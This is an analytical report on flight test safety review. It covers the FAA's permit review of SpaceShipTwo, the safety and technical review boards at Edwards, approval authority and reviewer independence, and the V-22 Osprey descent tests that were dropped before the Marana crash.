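FAA staff described pressure during the original review as well. The agency had 120 days to decide on an application and could pause that period when information was missing, but it did not do so for Scaled. Managers removed technical questions that did not directly concern public safety, and one evaluator complained that the answers came back "so washed out" that they no longer addressed the original questions. It isn't clear that better questions would have exposed the problem, since Scaled had not told the FAA that early unlocking could be catastrophic.

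### How far the legal remit explains the FAA's conduct

The FAA's job was to protect the public, not the crew. Its *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) distinguishes between the general public, who should have an acceptable level of safety, and people on board, who should know the risks. A 2004 law put off new regulations on commercial human spaceflight for eight years, and Congress later extended the delay to October 2015.

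By this standard the system worked, because the debris injured nobody on the ground and the main wreckage fell inside the permitted area. One light fragment drifted about 27 miles and landed on a golf course in a restricted zone, but this broke no rule because only SpaceShipTwo's predicted impact point had to stay outside that zone.

The remit therefore explains the filtered questions and the FAA's later argument that the waiver was only "procedurally" necessary. It does not explain why nobody checked the simulator runs and chase planes, which the FAA had cited as reasons to think the public was safe. Nor does it explain why managers did not ask Scaled to fix the analysis. The rule treats human error as a source of risk to the public, so asking about it was well within the agency's authority.

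Full compliance might not have saved the crew. The eCFR text requires the likelihood of major damage to safety-critical systems to be "remote", and an early unlocking could easily be more likely than that. But the company has to demonstrate by validation and verification only that it has met the stricter limit on death or serious injury to the public. Scaled could perhaps have listed the error, called it remote because of the pilots' training and received its permit, so the main benefit of compliance would have been that someone had to write the error down.

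### Changes to the vehicle and the rules

Virgin Galactic took over the test program and by July 2015 had fitted the second SpaceShipTwo with an electromechanical device that blocks the feather lock handle during critical phases of flight. If the device fails, it leaves the handle free, and the crew can also override it by a separate action. This makes sense because a lock that could not open would expose the crew to the danger of reentry without the feather, but it also means that the crew's procedures still matter.

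The company also added a warning to the handbook and a challenge-and-response procedure, so the copilot no longer moves the handle without involving the pilot. It added vibration to its simulator, which still could not reproduce the acceleration. A fix was ready within nine months, which suggests that recognizing the error as a hazard had been harder than engineering a barrier against it.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA work with industry on human factors guidance for operators. It also wanted permit reviewers to check whether any single action by the crew could be catastrophic, and to establish that existing controls were adequate before waiving the requirement to analyze human error. The board has no power to order such changes.

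As of July 2026, the eCFR still lists human errors among the hazards that a permit holder must analyze, and still defines the analysis in terms of risk to the public. Since 2018, a company has been able to use a different approach if it "clearly and convincingly" shows that the approach is equally safe. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in 2013 FAA managers put together the case for the waiver themselves. The FAA still listed its 2007 circular as active in July 2025.

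The regulation does not distinguish between a pilot who mishandles an emergency and one who makes a mistake when nothing else is wrong. Scaled's fault trees covered only mishandled emergencies, and a company could still make the same omission unless an FAA reviewer noticed it.

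## What technical and safety review boards do

A hazard analysis with a missing cause, like the one for SpaceShipTwo, can look complete to the people who wrote it, so test organizations have people outside the project review it before flight. Outside review alone is not enough, since Scaled's readiness reviews did not catch the omission. Its effectiveness depends heavily on what the reviewers have to look at and what happens when they disagree. Edwards has published detailed procedures for both.

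### Two reviews, in a fixed order

Every test plan that uses the 412th Test Wing's people, aircraft or equipment goes through two independent reviews. A technical review board asks whether the test will produce the intended data. A safety review board then accepts that answer and asks what could go wrong.

The rules for the technical review are in Edwards Air Force Base's *412 TW Test Plans* (2016), which Demsher still listed as a current reference in 2025. The test plan must state the objectives, the test points, the instruments and how engineers will analyze the measurements. If the team uses statistical methods, it must justify its choice of test points and give measures such as statistical power, the chance that the test would detect a real effect. If it does not use them, it must explain why. The board must include at least one independent engineer and, normally, an independent operations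 representative. A statistician joins when the test needs one.

The official in charge of the technical review then signs a memorandum rating the plan as adequate, adequate once the team makes the recommended changes, or inadequate. If the wing is only lending its resources to someone else's test, the official judges instead whether that is an appropriate use of them. A team can decline a recommendation, but it must give its reasons, and the reviewing official must alert the wing's technical director.

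The technical review comes first because the benefit of a test has to justify its risk. Demsher explains that the whole safety process assumes the test will meet its objectives. A dangerous test that cannot meet them has no such benefit, and the crew may have to fly it again. In the invented program of 60 spins from the discussion of hazard worksheets, repeating all 60 because an instrument recorded too slowly would double the chance of losing the aircraft, from about 0.3% to about 0.6%.

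Doing the technical review first also saves work, because hazards depend on the exact maneuvers. If technical reviewers added spins with the center of gravity farther aft, worksheets written for the original plan would be out of date. When the test plan and the safety plan conflict, the safety plan takes precedence.

Ideally, the same engineers and operators sit on both boards, since they already know the plan. On the safety board, however, they are not supposed to question whether the plan is technically adequate. This keeps the meeting on hazards, but it could silence a reviewer who now thinks the most dangerous test points are unnecessary. The operations reviewer can still raise this concern, because that job includes checking that the team chose the lowest-risk technique that efficiently meets the objectives.

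Some tests judged technically inadequate can apparently still reach the safety board. The team needs a signed memorandum to begin the safety review, but Demsher writes that the safety board's recommendation matters particularly for tests that "are not technically adequate".

### When one meeting does both jobs

A team may ask for a combined technical and safety review, which takes less time and fewer people, if its test is easy to understand, fairly simple or lower in risk. The technical review official has to agree before anyone plans the meeting, and the safety board's chair makes the final decision. The technical part still comes first, and the safety part cannot start until the technical review official confirms that the plan is adequate and mature enough.

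Combining the technical and safety reviews mainly sacrifices the time between them, when the team could revise its test plan and finish the hazard worksheets for the new version. In a combined review, the team sends out the worksheets before the technical reviewers have finished with the plan. If the technical reviewers change a maneuver in the morning, the safety reviewers have to work out that afternoon how the change affects the hazards, using worksheets written for the old maneuver. Demsher recommends a break between the two parts, such as lunch, so that reviewers start the second with "a fresh mindset". A combined review is generally unsuitable if it would take more than one working day.

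The Air Force makes an exception for students at its Test Pilot School, also at Edwards. Combined meetings are standard for their projects, whatever the proposed risk level. The course calendar is probably a large part of the reason, since Demsher also asks the safety office to review these projects ahead of other programs to keep the curriculum on schedule. However, inexperienced planners would seem to benefit more than most from time between the two reviews.

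### A safety review board at Edwards

In Demsher's ideal timeline, the safety plan's author requests a review 40 days before the first test. The wing's safety office approves or assigns the chair and checks that the reviewers are qualified. Four people from the test unit then sign to confirm that the package is ready: the author, the unit's test safety officer, a project operator or engineer, and a senior leader. Demsher tells the safety officer not to sign until the documents are mature, even if the unit is under schedule pressure.

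A board normally has at least a chair, a technical reviewer and an operations reviewer, all independent of the project. The technical reviewer must know the kind of test involved. The operations reviewer should have experience with both the type of aircraft and the type of test, but need not be a pilot. For a refueling test, the operations reviewer could be a tanker's boom operator. In rare, specialized cases, one person fills two of the three roles. The board can also bring in other specialists. For example, a test that deliberately overheats the brakes needs someone from the fire department, and a test of unapproved life support equipment needs a medical representative.

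The 412th Test Wing (2023) requires the team to send out the package at least three working days before the meeting and recommends five. The chair consults the reviewers and decides whether they had enough time. The officer expected to approve the test should normally not attend, because a senior person's presence could influence the rating.

The team opens the meeting with a briefing. Reviewers ask questions to understand the plan and find unlisted hazards. They would probably have to catch an omission like Scaled's at this stage, because the worksheets discussed afterward cover only the hazards and causes the team has thought of. Reviewers then go through the safety plan with the team and settle the severity and probability for each worksheet. They can recommend adding, changing or removing worksheets and precautions. The Flight Test Safety Committee describes this as a page-by-page discussion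 that can take from a few hours to several days.

The team can simply agree to make minor changes, known as "go-dos". The chair assigns an action item when a significant problem cannot be resolved in the meeting, often because the answer needs more research or someone who is not present. The chair also decides when the team has answered the item. An open item can change the risk rating or prevent approval of the test points it affects.

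Once the worksheets are done, the reviewers and chair deliberate on the remaining risk. They can still question the team, and the chair can postpone the assessment if important information is missing. The chair then polls the reviewers on each hazard and on the test as a whole. If they disagree, the chair tries to bring them to a consensus and decides if that fails.

A reviewer who still disagrees is expected to write a "coordination comment", which goes to the approving officer. The chair's summary must also record the disagreement. Reviewers may not protest by refusing to sign, since a signature shows only that they took part. This rule is sensible because a missing signature could delay a test without giving the approving officer an argument to consider.

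By the time of the poll, each reviewer has seen the team's proposed rating and the reasons for it, and has heard the others talk. Three matching votes after a long discussion are therefore weaker evidence than three matching estimates made separately. Reviewers could write down their ratings before the meeting, which would take little effort and would show the chair where they disagree.

Finally, the chair recommends whether to carry out the test. If the board advises against all or part of a medium- or high-risk test, the 412th Test Wing requires written reasons, but the approving officer can reject the advice. The test unit or the chair can call a non-punitive debrief on training, process or policy problems that came up during the review.

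### Lighter reviews for simpler tests

A full board would be excessive for many tests. Edwards has four kinds of safety review, and the chair chooses among the first three based mainly on the test's size, complexity, maturity and expected risk.

| Review | Suitable tests | Minimum safety reviewers | If reviewers disagree on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal board | Complex or higher-risk tests | Chair, technical reviewer, operations reviewer | Chair decides |
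| Combined board | Easily understood, simpler or lower-risk tests; student projects | Same | Chair decides |
| Electronic review | Easily understood tests with little expected controversy | Same | Chair may call a meeting, then decides |
| Negligible-risk review | Tests equivalent to routine operations | Independent test safety officer and one other reviewer | Test needs a fuller review |

In an electronic review, the reviewers read the package at the same time and normally comment within five working days. Everyone involved must be able to see the whole discussion. The team should still start 40 days ahead, in case the review turns into a formal meeting. Written comments leave a good record, but reviewers cannot follow up a hesitant answer on the spot.

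Negligible-risk reviews are for activities such as checking special instruments or collecting data during a flight that would happen anyway. Envelope expansion does not qualify if the wing is accepting the risk to the aircraft. Demsher traces the category to a 2014 policy that capped negligible risk at $600, a mishap cost of $60,000 multiplied by a probability of 1%. The same cap explains which other cells of the current matrix count as negligible. For example, marginal damage at level D costs at most $600,000 and has a probability of at most 0.1%, so its expected cost is also at most $600. The Air Force therefore uses expected cost at the bottom of the scale.

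Negligible-risk reviews have a stricter rule on disagreement than formal boards. All the reviewers must agree that the risk is negligible, and the plan's author or the approving officer can also disqualify the test. On a formal board, the chair can overrule a lone reviewer who thinks a test is more dangerous than the others do. The stricter rule is reasonable because a false alarm leads only to a fuller review, and it also makes the shorter process harder to abuse. Demsher remarks that the hardest part is often getting the safety office to agree that a test meets the criteria.

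### Readiness reviews at NASA and in industry

Other organizations arrange the work differently. The Navy has its own approval system for test plans, and the FAA manages flight test risk under its Order 4040.26. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, also at Edwards, has guidance that covers all its flight activities and hazardous ground tests and describes an Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review Board. For some projects the center also forms a Flight Readiness Review Board, which reports to the first board. This lets a smaller group study one project closely while the main board keeps track of the center's other work.

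The name of NASA's main board refers to both the aircraft's fitness to fly and the safety of the planned flight, which the Air Force reviews separately. The Air Force safety board at Edwards relies on airworthiness assessments from other organizations. Demsher recommends having the final assessments before the board meets, and the chair may reconvene the board if a late one shows new hazards or a higher risk than expected. Having one board review both subjects should make it less likely that a hazard is missed because each review left it to the other.

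For private companies, Flight Test & Safety Consultants' *Flight Readiness Review (FRR)* (2012) offers a checklist for the board that meets before a first flight. The board confirms that the aircraft is flightworthy and properly instrumented, that mechanics have finished all engineering work orders, and that the aircraft has its airworthiness certificate. It also checks that the test plan is complete and there is a plan for known technical risks.

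Most of these items are about whether earlier work is finished. This matters just before a flight, when an unfinished repair could kill someone, but a finished hazard analysis can still have a cause missing. This may be partly why readiness reviews did not help SpaceShipTwo. Reviewers who mainly confirm that an analysis exists have little occasion to examine its assumptions about the pilots.

### Measuring what the boards add

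These procedures do not prove that the boards make flying safer. Accidents are too rare to judge a board by, but its effect on the packages it reviews is much easier to measure. At Edwards, each team proposes a risk level before the review and the board sets one afterward, so the wing could count how often the board raised the rating. The safety office gives packages three-digit serial numbers that restart each year, which allows up to 999 packages a year. A sample of 400 would give the share of raised ratings to within about five percentage points.

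The Air Force collects some of the necessary information. The Air Force Test Center wants its internal archive of lessons learned to include "value added from the safety review process", along with unexpected hazards and how well the controls worked. The Air Force Research Laboratory's rules refer to its safety office's appraisal of review boards (AFRL, 2023). These records and appraisals would be much better evidence than the requirement to collect them.

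A count of the ratings a board raises would still be hard to interpret. A low count could mean that the board approves whatever it receives, or that teams have learned to rate their tests honestly. Demsher also encourages teams to show reviewers early drafts, so the most useful criticism may come before the official package exists, and the count would miss it. Comparing the first draft with the approved plan would capture more, especially if the comparison separated changes to the flying, such as a smaller step between test points, from changes to the wording.

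An understandable complaint about safety reviews is that they become paperwork. A team at Edwards may need two reviews, several sets of signatures and more than a month of preparation, and people who do this often can learn to write what a board will accept. Demsher warns that a board may spend significant time rewording worksheets if the reviewers first see them in the official package.

The Edwards documents justify the paperwork by its practical use. Demsher calls the test package a contract between the team and the officer who accepts the risk, and everyone involved in the test also relies on it to know which hazards to expect and what to do about them. Vague wording can therefore be a safety problem. The 412th Test Wing also tells authors to concentrate on hazards, precautions and responsibility for mishaps instead of repeating technical details from the test plan.

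This is a good reason to write clear instructions, but a weaker reason to hold long meetings to produce them. An editor could fix most of the wording beforehand. The board's time is better spent on questions that need experienced outsiders, especially which hazards or causes are missing.

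## Who gives the approval, and how independent the reviewers are

The test execution authority is the commander or director who decides, after the safety review, whether a test may proceed. One signature both approves the test and accepts the residual risk. The Air Force Test Center does not treat a lack of objection as approval.

### The approval ladder

The board's risk rating determines how senior the signer must be. In the Air Force, several squadrons normally make up a group, and several groups make up a wing. The Air Force Test Center oversees two test wings and the Arnold complex.

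| Overall risk | Who approves | Who receives notice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Squadron commander or equivalent | Group commander |
| Medium | Group commander or equivalent | Wing commander |
| High | Center commander, who has delegated this to the wing commanders | Center commander and safety chief; Air Force Materiel Command, the center's parent |

Maj. Gen. Scott Cain delegated high-risk approval to the wing commanders in a memorandum of August 9, 2024, which Demsher cites. They may not pass it on to their deputies. The wing commander and the center's safety chief would otherwise both review a high-risk package before the center commander decided. Under the delegation, no officer above the wing has to see the package before approval. The wing must tell the center's safety office before the test, preferably within 24 hours of the approval, so the center can object if someone there acts on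 the notice.

The approver comes from the chain of command of the unit running the test, even when another organization owns most of the aircraft at risk. An outside owner must receive notice before a high-risk test, but the Air Force does not need the owner's permission. Demsher adds that the approver of a low-risk test must be at least a lieutenant colonel or the civilian equivalent, and be someone who "owns the mission", answers for its success and can direct resources.

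Having an officer who directs resources also approve the risk is to some extent a conflict of interest. The reasoning is that accepting a risk means weighing it against a benefit, so the person who decides should be responsible for both. Such an officer can also fund another month of simulation instead of flying, which an outside reviewer cannot do.

Deputies can approve low- and medium-risk tests when the commander is unavailable. The commander decides what counts as unavailable, and an important meeting can be enough. The commander must explicitly delegate the authority, but can do so verbally. If the deputy is also away, the decision moves up a level. Anyone required to attend the board as a member of the test team may not approve the same test.

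The center also requires a team that wants to lower a test's rating partway through to get approval at the original, higher level, so the team can't avoid that approval by downgrading the test. If a test becomes more dangerous, the team needs approval at the new level. Only the approver or a more senior officer can restart a test suspended for safety. A new commander takes over every risk that predecessors accepted and must be told what those risks are.

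### What the board controls

The board alone sets the risk level, which determines who must approve the test. The approver cannot lower the level, and passing the decision to a more senior officer does not change it. Suppose a team estimates a 0.05% chance of losing an aircraft, which would make the test medium risk, but the reviewers estimate 0.2%. The test is then high risk, and the team has to convince the wing commander instead of the group commander.

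This power ends at the top of the risk scale. Any test with more than a 0.1% chance of destroying an aircraft is high risk, so a board sends the package to the same officer whether it puts the chance of losing the jet at 0.2% or 30%. Reviewers who think a test is exceptionally dangerous have to say so in words. They also can't rate a test "unacceptable". Even when they recommend against a test, the approver decides whether the risk is tolerable.

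The chair also has leverage because only the chair can close action items. The chair normally signs the package after closing every item, and the package cannot go forward for approval without that signature. If the team then changes its plan in a way that might alter the risk, the chair can withdraw the signature and reconvene the board.

This is the closest the board comes to holding a test back. A test with an unresolved action item can apparently still reach the approver, because Demsher advises teams to bring the person who raised the item to the approval briefing.

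The test team controls what goes into the plan. If reviewers want smaller steps between test points, they can recommend them, and the chair can assign the team an action item to justify the larger ones. If the team keeps its original steps, the board can rate the risk of the plan as written, which may send it to a more senior officer. The reviewers can't impose the smaller steps themselves, but they can try to persuade that officer to make them a condition of approval.

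### Recorded dissent

Reviewers who disagree say so in coordination comments. The 412th Test Wing also lets people use these comments to express confidence in a plan, so writing one does not automatically mark someone as a dissenter. The chair can allow anyone with a relevant technical or safety concern to write one, including people who were not on the board.

The team must answer each comment in writing unless the commenter says no answer is needed. The commenter can then reply, and the chair decides whether the approver needs anything more to judge the dispute. Before signing, the approver must read every comment and settle any that remain open, which can mean rejecting them.

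Two practices make it easier to overlook a disagreement. If the person who wrote a comment does not reply to the team's answer, the Air Force treats the comment as resolved, even though that person may only have been busy or tired of arguing. Reviewers can also let the chair sign for them. Demsher notes that the chair typically asks about this at the end of the meeting, when a reviewer who still has doubts has to delay people who want to leave. But Demsher advises reviewers with comments to sign for themselves.

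### Whether this amounts to stopping power

The board can delay a test, move the decision to a more senior officer and make approval uncomfortable, but it cannot stop a commander who has heard the objections and still wants to go ahead.

The discomfort probably matters a good deal, because a commander who overrides a written recommendation knows that investigators will find it if the aircraft crashes. Few officers would want to explain that decision, and many would first ask the team for another mitigation. But this only works when the board has objected clearly. If it recommends flying with a few reservations, the commander can approve the flight and cite the board's recommendation if something goes wrong.

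An analyst could settle much of the question by using the written recommendations and signed packages to count how often approvers reject a board's advice. If they almost never do, the advice works as a veto in practice. If they regularly do, the outcomes of those tests would be well worth studying.

### What the Air Force means by independent

The Air Force Test Center defines an independent review as one by people who have no vested interest in achieving the test objectives and were not directly responsible for developing the test package. People have a vested interest if their finances, professional standing or reputation "are expected to be directly affected" by their personal stake or involvement. Project engineers, the project's aircrew and the approver cannot serve as reviewers.

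The definition leaves room for people who are fairly close to the test:

- **Helping with the plan.** A reviewer may have had limited involvement in preparing the safety plan. Demsher also encourages teams to show reviewers early drafts, which does not necessarily make them less independent.
- **Taking part in the test.** Someone who will work on the test is not automatically ineligible.
- **Belonging to the same unit.** Reviewers should come from outside the test unit, especially for medium- and high-risk tests, but they do not have to.

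There are decent reasons for all of these. Few people know how a particular jet behaves in a spin, and excluding everyone who works near it could leave a board that doesn't know the aircraft well enough to spot obvious problems. A reviewer who will be in the chase aircraft has a strong personal reason to look for hazards. Advice is more useful early, when the team can still change the test easily.

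Reviewers who helped write a control may struggle to see its flaws. Reviewers from the test team's squadron may depend on the team's commander for their next assignment, or need the team's engineers to review their own test next month. The definition covers direct effects on a person's career, but these pressures are mostly indirect.

The team also helps choose its reviewers. The people who write a safety plan can pick from a list of trained reviewers, propose someone new and suggest a chair from an approved list. The safety office and the chair must agree to the choices and can require additional reviewers, but the team can still suggest someone other than a reviewer it found difficult last time.

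If a board that includes reviewers from the test unit rates a test as more dangerous than the team proposed, the chair must decide whether to repeat the review with different people. This is a sensible way to get more independent reviewers for a riskier test. But it doesn't help when reviewers from the unit agree too readily with a low rating, which is more worrying. A second review of a sample of the low ratings they agreed to would be a better check.

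The rules for the chair are stricter. The chair must be a government employee and either work full-time in safety or have the formal approval of the wing's chief of safety. The organization running the test may not control or influence the chair, who must also have direct access to the commander.

The chair's independence depends on which commander approves the test. For a low-risk test, that is the squadron commander, who normally has no authority over the wing safety office that appoints the chair. For a high-risk test under the 2024 delegation, it is the wing commander, who also commands that office. Demsher writes that the office's own safety officers always meet the requirements for independence. They are independent of the project, but less obviously independent of the commander who will accept or reject their advice.

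To limit this influence, the center advises the approver to stay away from the board. It added this advice in its 2022 revision, partly because a senior visitor might undermine the chair. An approver with an extraordinary reason to attend does not vote or join the discussion. But an approver who stays away learns about the debate second-hand, from the chair's summary, the comments and the test team's briefing. For medium-risk tests at Edwards, the group commander therefore requires the chair or a stand-in to attend the briefing, along with the project's aircrew and engineers, and will not sign until someone has written up what they said.

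### NASA's separate line of authority

NASA gave its technical reviewers more formal power after losing the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on reentry, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program controlled its own technical requirements and the waivers to them while also being responsible for cost and schedule. It recommended that only a separate engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and not responsible for the schedule, be able to grant those waivers.

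NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medical matters. They report through a separate chain from the program managers, and the programs do not control their funding. A manager who wants to accept a significant safety risk needs their formal agreement and the consent of the people who will be exposed to it. At Edwards, a project pilot or test engineer signs to confirm that the package is ready for review, not to consent to the risk that remains afterward.

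If a NASA manager and a technical authority cannot agree, the dispute goes up both reporting lines and can reach the administrator, who runs the agency. Other employees can also formally dissent and ask for a decision at a higher level. A coordination comment, by contrast, goes to the officer who owns the mission, and that officer can settle it alone.

The new arrangement still let NASA's administrator approve a launch over safety objections. At the readiness review for the shuttle Discovery in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching because foam could still break off from part of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to fly anyway. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew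 in July and landed safely.

The safe landing is weak evidence of who was right, because even with a 5% chance of loss, the shuttle would have come home 19 times out of 20. It matters more that the disagreement reached the top of the agency before launch, and that Griffin knew the engineers' objections when he overruled them. But he also had a schedule to worry about, with a space station to finish before the shuttles retired. NASA's reviewers work for the agency, though not for the program they review.

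### Reviewers on a company's payroll

An aircraft manufacturer usually employs both the reviewers and the managers who want the test. Demsher advises against using a prime contractor's employees as independent reviewers of Air Force tests, because their company has a financial interest in the system under review.

The Air Force definition gives mixed results when applied inside a company. An engineer whose bonus depends on the date of a first flight clearly has a vested interest. A salaried engineer on another program may not, if the company is large and has many products. In a small company with one important aircraft, nearly everyone's job could depend on the result. A company can bring in consultants, who are less tied to the aircraft but may want to be hired again.

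Government review does not always fill this gap. When a company flies its own aircraft on an Air Force range, the program office can make the company responsible for the risk to that aircraft. The Air Force board then reviews only the danger to the public and to Air Force people and property. Demsher suggests that such a board would typically need a chair, an operations representative and someone from range safety, even for envelope expansion, but not the engineers who would normally study flutter or loss of control.

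In one of Demsher's examples, Air Force staff sit in the control room and help a contractor watch safety-of-test parameters, the measurements that engineers check against set limits during test points. The Air Force approver can decide which test points they may take part in. Refusing a test point protects the Air Force from blame for a missed warning, but it does not necessarily stop the test, because the company can carry on with its own people and bear all the risk.

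### Advice or a veto

The best argument for an advisory board is that it leaves one person responsible for the decision, which makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has examined the risks. If the board had a veto, a commander could say that the reviewers had passed the test, and the reviewers could say that they had only judged the documents they received.

A veto might also make reviewers too cautious, because they would share the blame for a crash but would seldom suffer for a delay. Caution about test flights can shift the danger to pilots who fly the aircraft in service. If nobody tests how a fighter behaves near its limits, a squadron pilot may find out later, without telemetry or a spin parachute.

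Critics can reply that the approver has an equally strong incentive to approve. The commander answers for the success of the mission, and delay is a visible, immediate failure, whereas a flight with a 1% chance of losing the aircraft usually ends safely. An officer could take that chance several times and gain a reputation for good judgment. Reviewers outside the program who held a veto would only need to be free of this pressure, not wiser than commanders. The Columbia investigators wanted this kind of separation for waivers, and the Air Force already accepts something like it in range safety officers, who can end an uncrewed flight that threatens the public.

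A range safety officer and a safety review board are only partly comparable. The officer applies limits agreed on before the flight, such as a boundary the vehicle must not cross. The board judges whether a new test is worth its risk, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Vetoes seem better suited to clear limits than to overall judgments.

For the overall judgment, a more modest change would bring much of the benefit. When a board recommends against a test, or a reviewer maintains a written objection to the risk rating, the decision could go automatically to the next commander up. One person would still be accountable, but that person would be a step further from the schedule. Commanders at Edwards can already choose to pass a decision up. Making this automatic for contested high-risk tests would return those decisions to the center commander, who held that authority before it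 was delegated. This should add little work unless such disputes are common, in which case the center commander ought to know about them.

Boards review the plans that teams bring them, so they can do little to stop managers from cutting test points to save time or money, as managers did on the V-22. A veto or a more senior approver would not help with a test that nobody proposes to fly.

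## Test conditions dropped from the V-22 Osprey program

The V-22 Osprey is a tiltrotor, a transport aircraft with a rotor at each wingtip. The rotors face upward for takeoff and landing, like a helicopter's, and tilt forward in cruise to work as propellers. Bell and Boeing built it, and the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) oversaw its development, mainly for the Marine Corps. On April 8, 2000, a V-22 rolled over while landing at Marana, Arizona, and all 19 Marines aboard died. The program had flown less than a third of a planned set of tests that included fast descents at low forward speed, the condition that led to the crash.

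### Why a tiltrotor rolls

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. An aircraft that sinks quickly with little forward speed descends into air its own rotor has just disturbed. When the upward flow past the rotor approaches the speed of the air the rotor pushes down, air starts to circulate around the rotor in a ring, and the rotor loses lift, a condition called vortex ring state. Adding power, the natural response to sinking too fast, makes it worse. Forward speed prevents it by carrying the rotor into undisturbed air.

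In the simplest theory, the speed of the downwash at a hovering rotor is

v = √(T / 2ρA)

where T is the thrust, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area the rotor sweeps. The V-22 is heavy for the size of its rotors, so its downwash is fast, and it should have to sink faster than a comparable helicopter to enter vortex ring state. However, it can also build up a high sink rate very quickly. Test pilots pulled the thrust lever all the way back in a simulator at 40 knots, and within three seconds the simulated aircraft went from level flight to a descent of more than 3,000 feet per minute.

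Because the V-22's rotors are side by side, one can lose lift while the other keeps it. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the Secretary of Defense appointed in December 2000, this can happen when the aircraft turns its nose at low speed while close to vortex ring state. The flight controls make the turn by tilting one rotor backward and the other forward, which can push the rotor on the inside of the turn into vortex ring state. The aircraft then rolls toward that side, and a pilot who tries to level the wings can make the roll worse. A helicopter in vortex ring state usually just drops. The Navy and Marine Corps recorded six such helicopter accidents from 1988 to early 2001, and five were hard landings with some damage.

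### The four losses

Four V-22s crashed between the first flight in 1989 and the end of 2000. The causes below come from the panel's April 2001 report.

| Loss | Kind of flight | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Developmental test; the aircraft's first flight | 0 | Miswiring of two of the three rate gyros in the flight controls |
| July 1992, Quantico, Virginia | Development aircraft on approach to an airfield | 7 | Leaked oil entered an engine and started a fire, which destroyed the backup drive shaft for that engine's rotor |
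| April 2000, Marana | Operational evaluation | 19 | Vortex ring state, most likely on one side |
| December 2000, North Carolina | Squadron training | 4 | A hydraulic line failed, and a software flaw caused loss of control when the pilot reset the system |

In developmental testing, specialist test pilots from the manufacturers and the Navy expand the flight envelope. In an operational evaluation, pilots with recent experience in ordinary squadrons fly realistic missions within limits that NAVAIR has already cleared. The crew at Marana was flying a simulated night assault as part of an operational evaluation, with 15 Marines in the back. The panel wrote that an operational evaluation "should not be discovering major safety issues".

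### How the descent tests shrank

The best account of the cuts is *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter and briefing from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The flight test program began in February 1997 and fell behind schedule immediately. Aircraft needed modifications and unplanned maintenance, and new test requirements kept appearing. Managers restructured the program several times, partly by removing tests and using simulators instead.

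The V-22 program cut the flying-qualities tests of the flight control system from 103 conditions to 49, and crews flew only 33 of those. The 16 unflown conditions were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with the aircraft heavily loaded. Some of the original 103 conditions were meant to investigate vortex ring state. GAO attributes the reduction to "cost and schedule recovery" and does not name the official who approved it.

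The panel attributes a closely related decision to NAVAIR, which chose not to explore descent rates further after the operational test team said it could work within the flight manual's limit. The manual limited descents to 800 feet per minute at speeds below 40 knots. Pilots had flown ten test points below 40 knots to check that limit. Seven of the points exceeded it, and the fastest descent reached 1,700 feet per minute at 8 knots.

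In tests after the crash, pilots increased the sink rate by 500 feet per minute at a time and first entered full vortex ring state at between 2,600 and 3,900 feet per minute. NAVAIR had stopped at 1,700. Only two more steps would have taken it to 2,700, which is within that range, although the exact boundary depends on speed and weight.

Flying the 16 heavyweight conditions might not have revealed vortex ring state. A heavier aircraft has a faster downwash, so it should enter that state at a higher sink rate. Testers would have had to keep increasing the sink rate until the aircraft entered it, and a test meant only to confirm the 800-foot-per-minute limit would have ended before then.

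Simulation could not replace these flights because the contractor's simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. GAO also found that managers of military programs generally had reason to postpone difficult tests, since a failure could make a program look bad and expose it to budget cuts. GAO does not show that this motive drove the V-22 test cuts, which schedule and cost are enough to explain.

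The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who judges new weapons independently of the services buying them, issued a report in November 2000. According to the passages GAO quotes, officials knew vortex ring state was possible when they set the limits for the evaluation, but did not expect the violent roll. A pilot might get no recognizable warning before it began. The director wanted more testing of the danger area and of several V-22s flying close together. Developmental crews had spent only four flights, or 11.7 hours, on formation flying before the Marana crash.

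### What a safety board could have seen

If a board like those at Edwards had reviewed the plan for the Marana flight, it would have read about a night approach by experienced pilots in an aircraft with a published descent limit. The reviewers could have asked what would happen if a crew exceeded that limit. But the planners had no reason to list the descent tests that other people had removed from an earlier phase, so the reviewers would have learned of them only by comparing the original test program with the flights actually made.

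Under rules like those at Edwards, a team that drops a test no longer needs a hazard analysis, a risk rating or a signature for it. But dropping the test can leave a danger undiscovered until someone else encounters it. Developmental pilots checked the V-22's descent limit above 10,000 feet, where they had room to recover from a roll, but the crew at Marana lost control at about 300 feet.

Later reviews gave NAVAIR a chance to notice the gap. Before the operational evaluation, it held a flight readiness review to decide whether the cleared envelope was adequate and the aircraft was safe to hand over. The program also obtained waivers for shortcomings such as the lack of clearance to fly in icing. It requested 21 in all, and none of the examples GAO lists concerns the missing descent tests. The program needed waivers for unmet requirements, but apparently not for untested flight conditions.

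A readiness review could close this gap by starting with a list of every planned test condition the program had not flown. For each one, a named official would explain why it was safe to proceed without the data and sign the decision. This would not stop a determined manager from cutting tests, but the people approving the next phase would see what had been cut.

The program's hazard records would not have helped much. A 1995 record covered loss of rotor lift and rated it potentially catastrophic but remote. It did not mention a roll and listed only one control, "Training", which the Air Force ranks last among ways to control a hazard. By January 2001, the program had closed 80 safety records with the same rating. The panel thought the program defined "remote" too conservatively for the ratings to help managers choose between risks.

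### The later descent tests

NAVAIR's test team began looking for the boundary less than three months after Marana. It had completed 57 test events when the December crash grounded the fleet, and it resumed testing after the V-22 returned to flight in 2002. NAVAIR's *V-22 Starts High Rate of Descent Testing* describes a plan for pilots to first confirm that the 800-foot limit was safe for the fleet and then explore beyond it.

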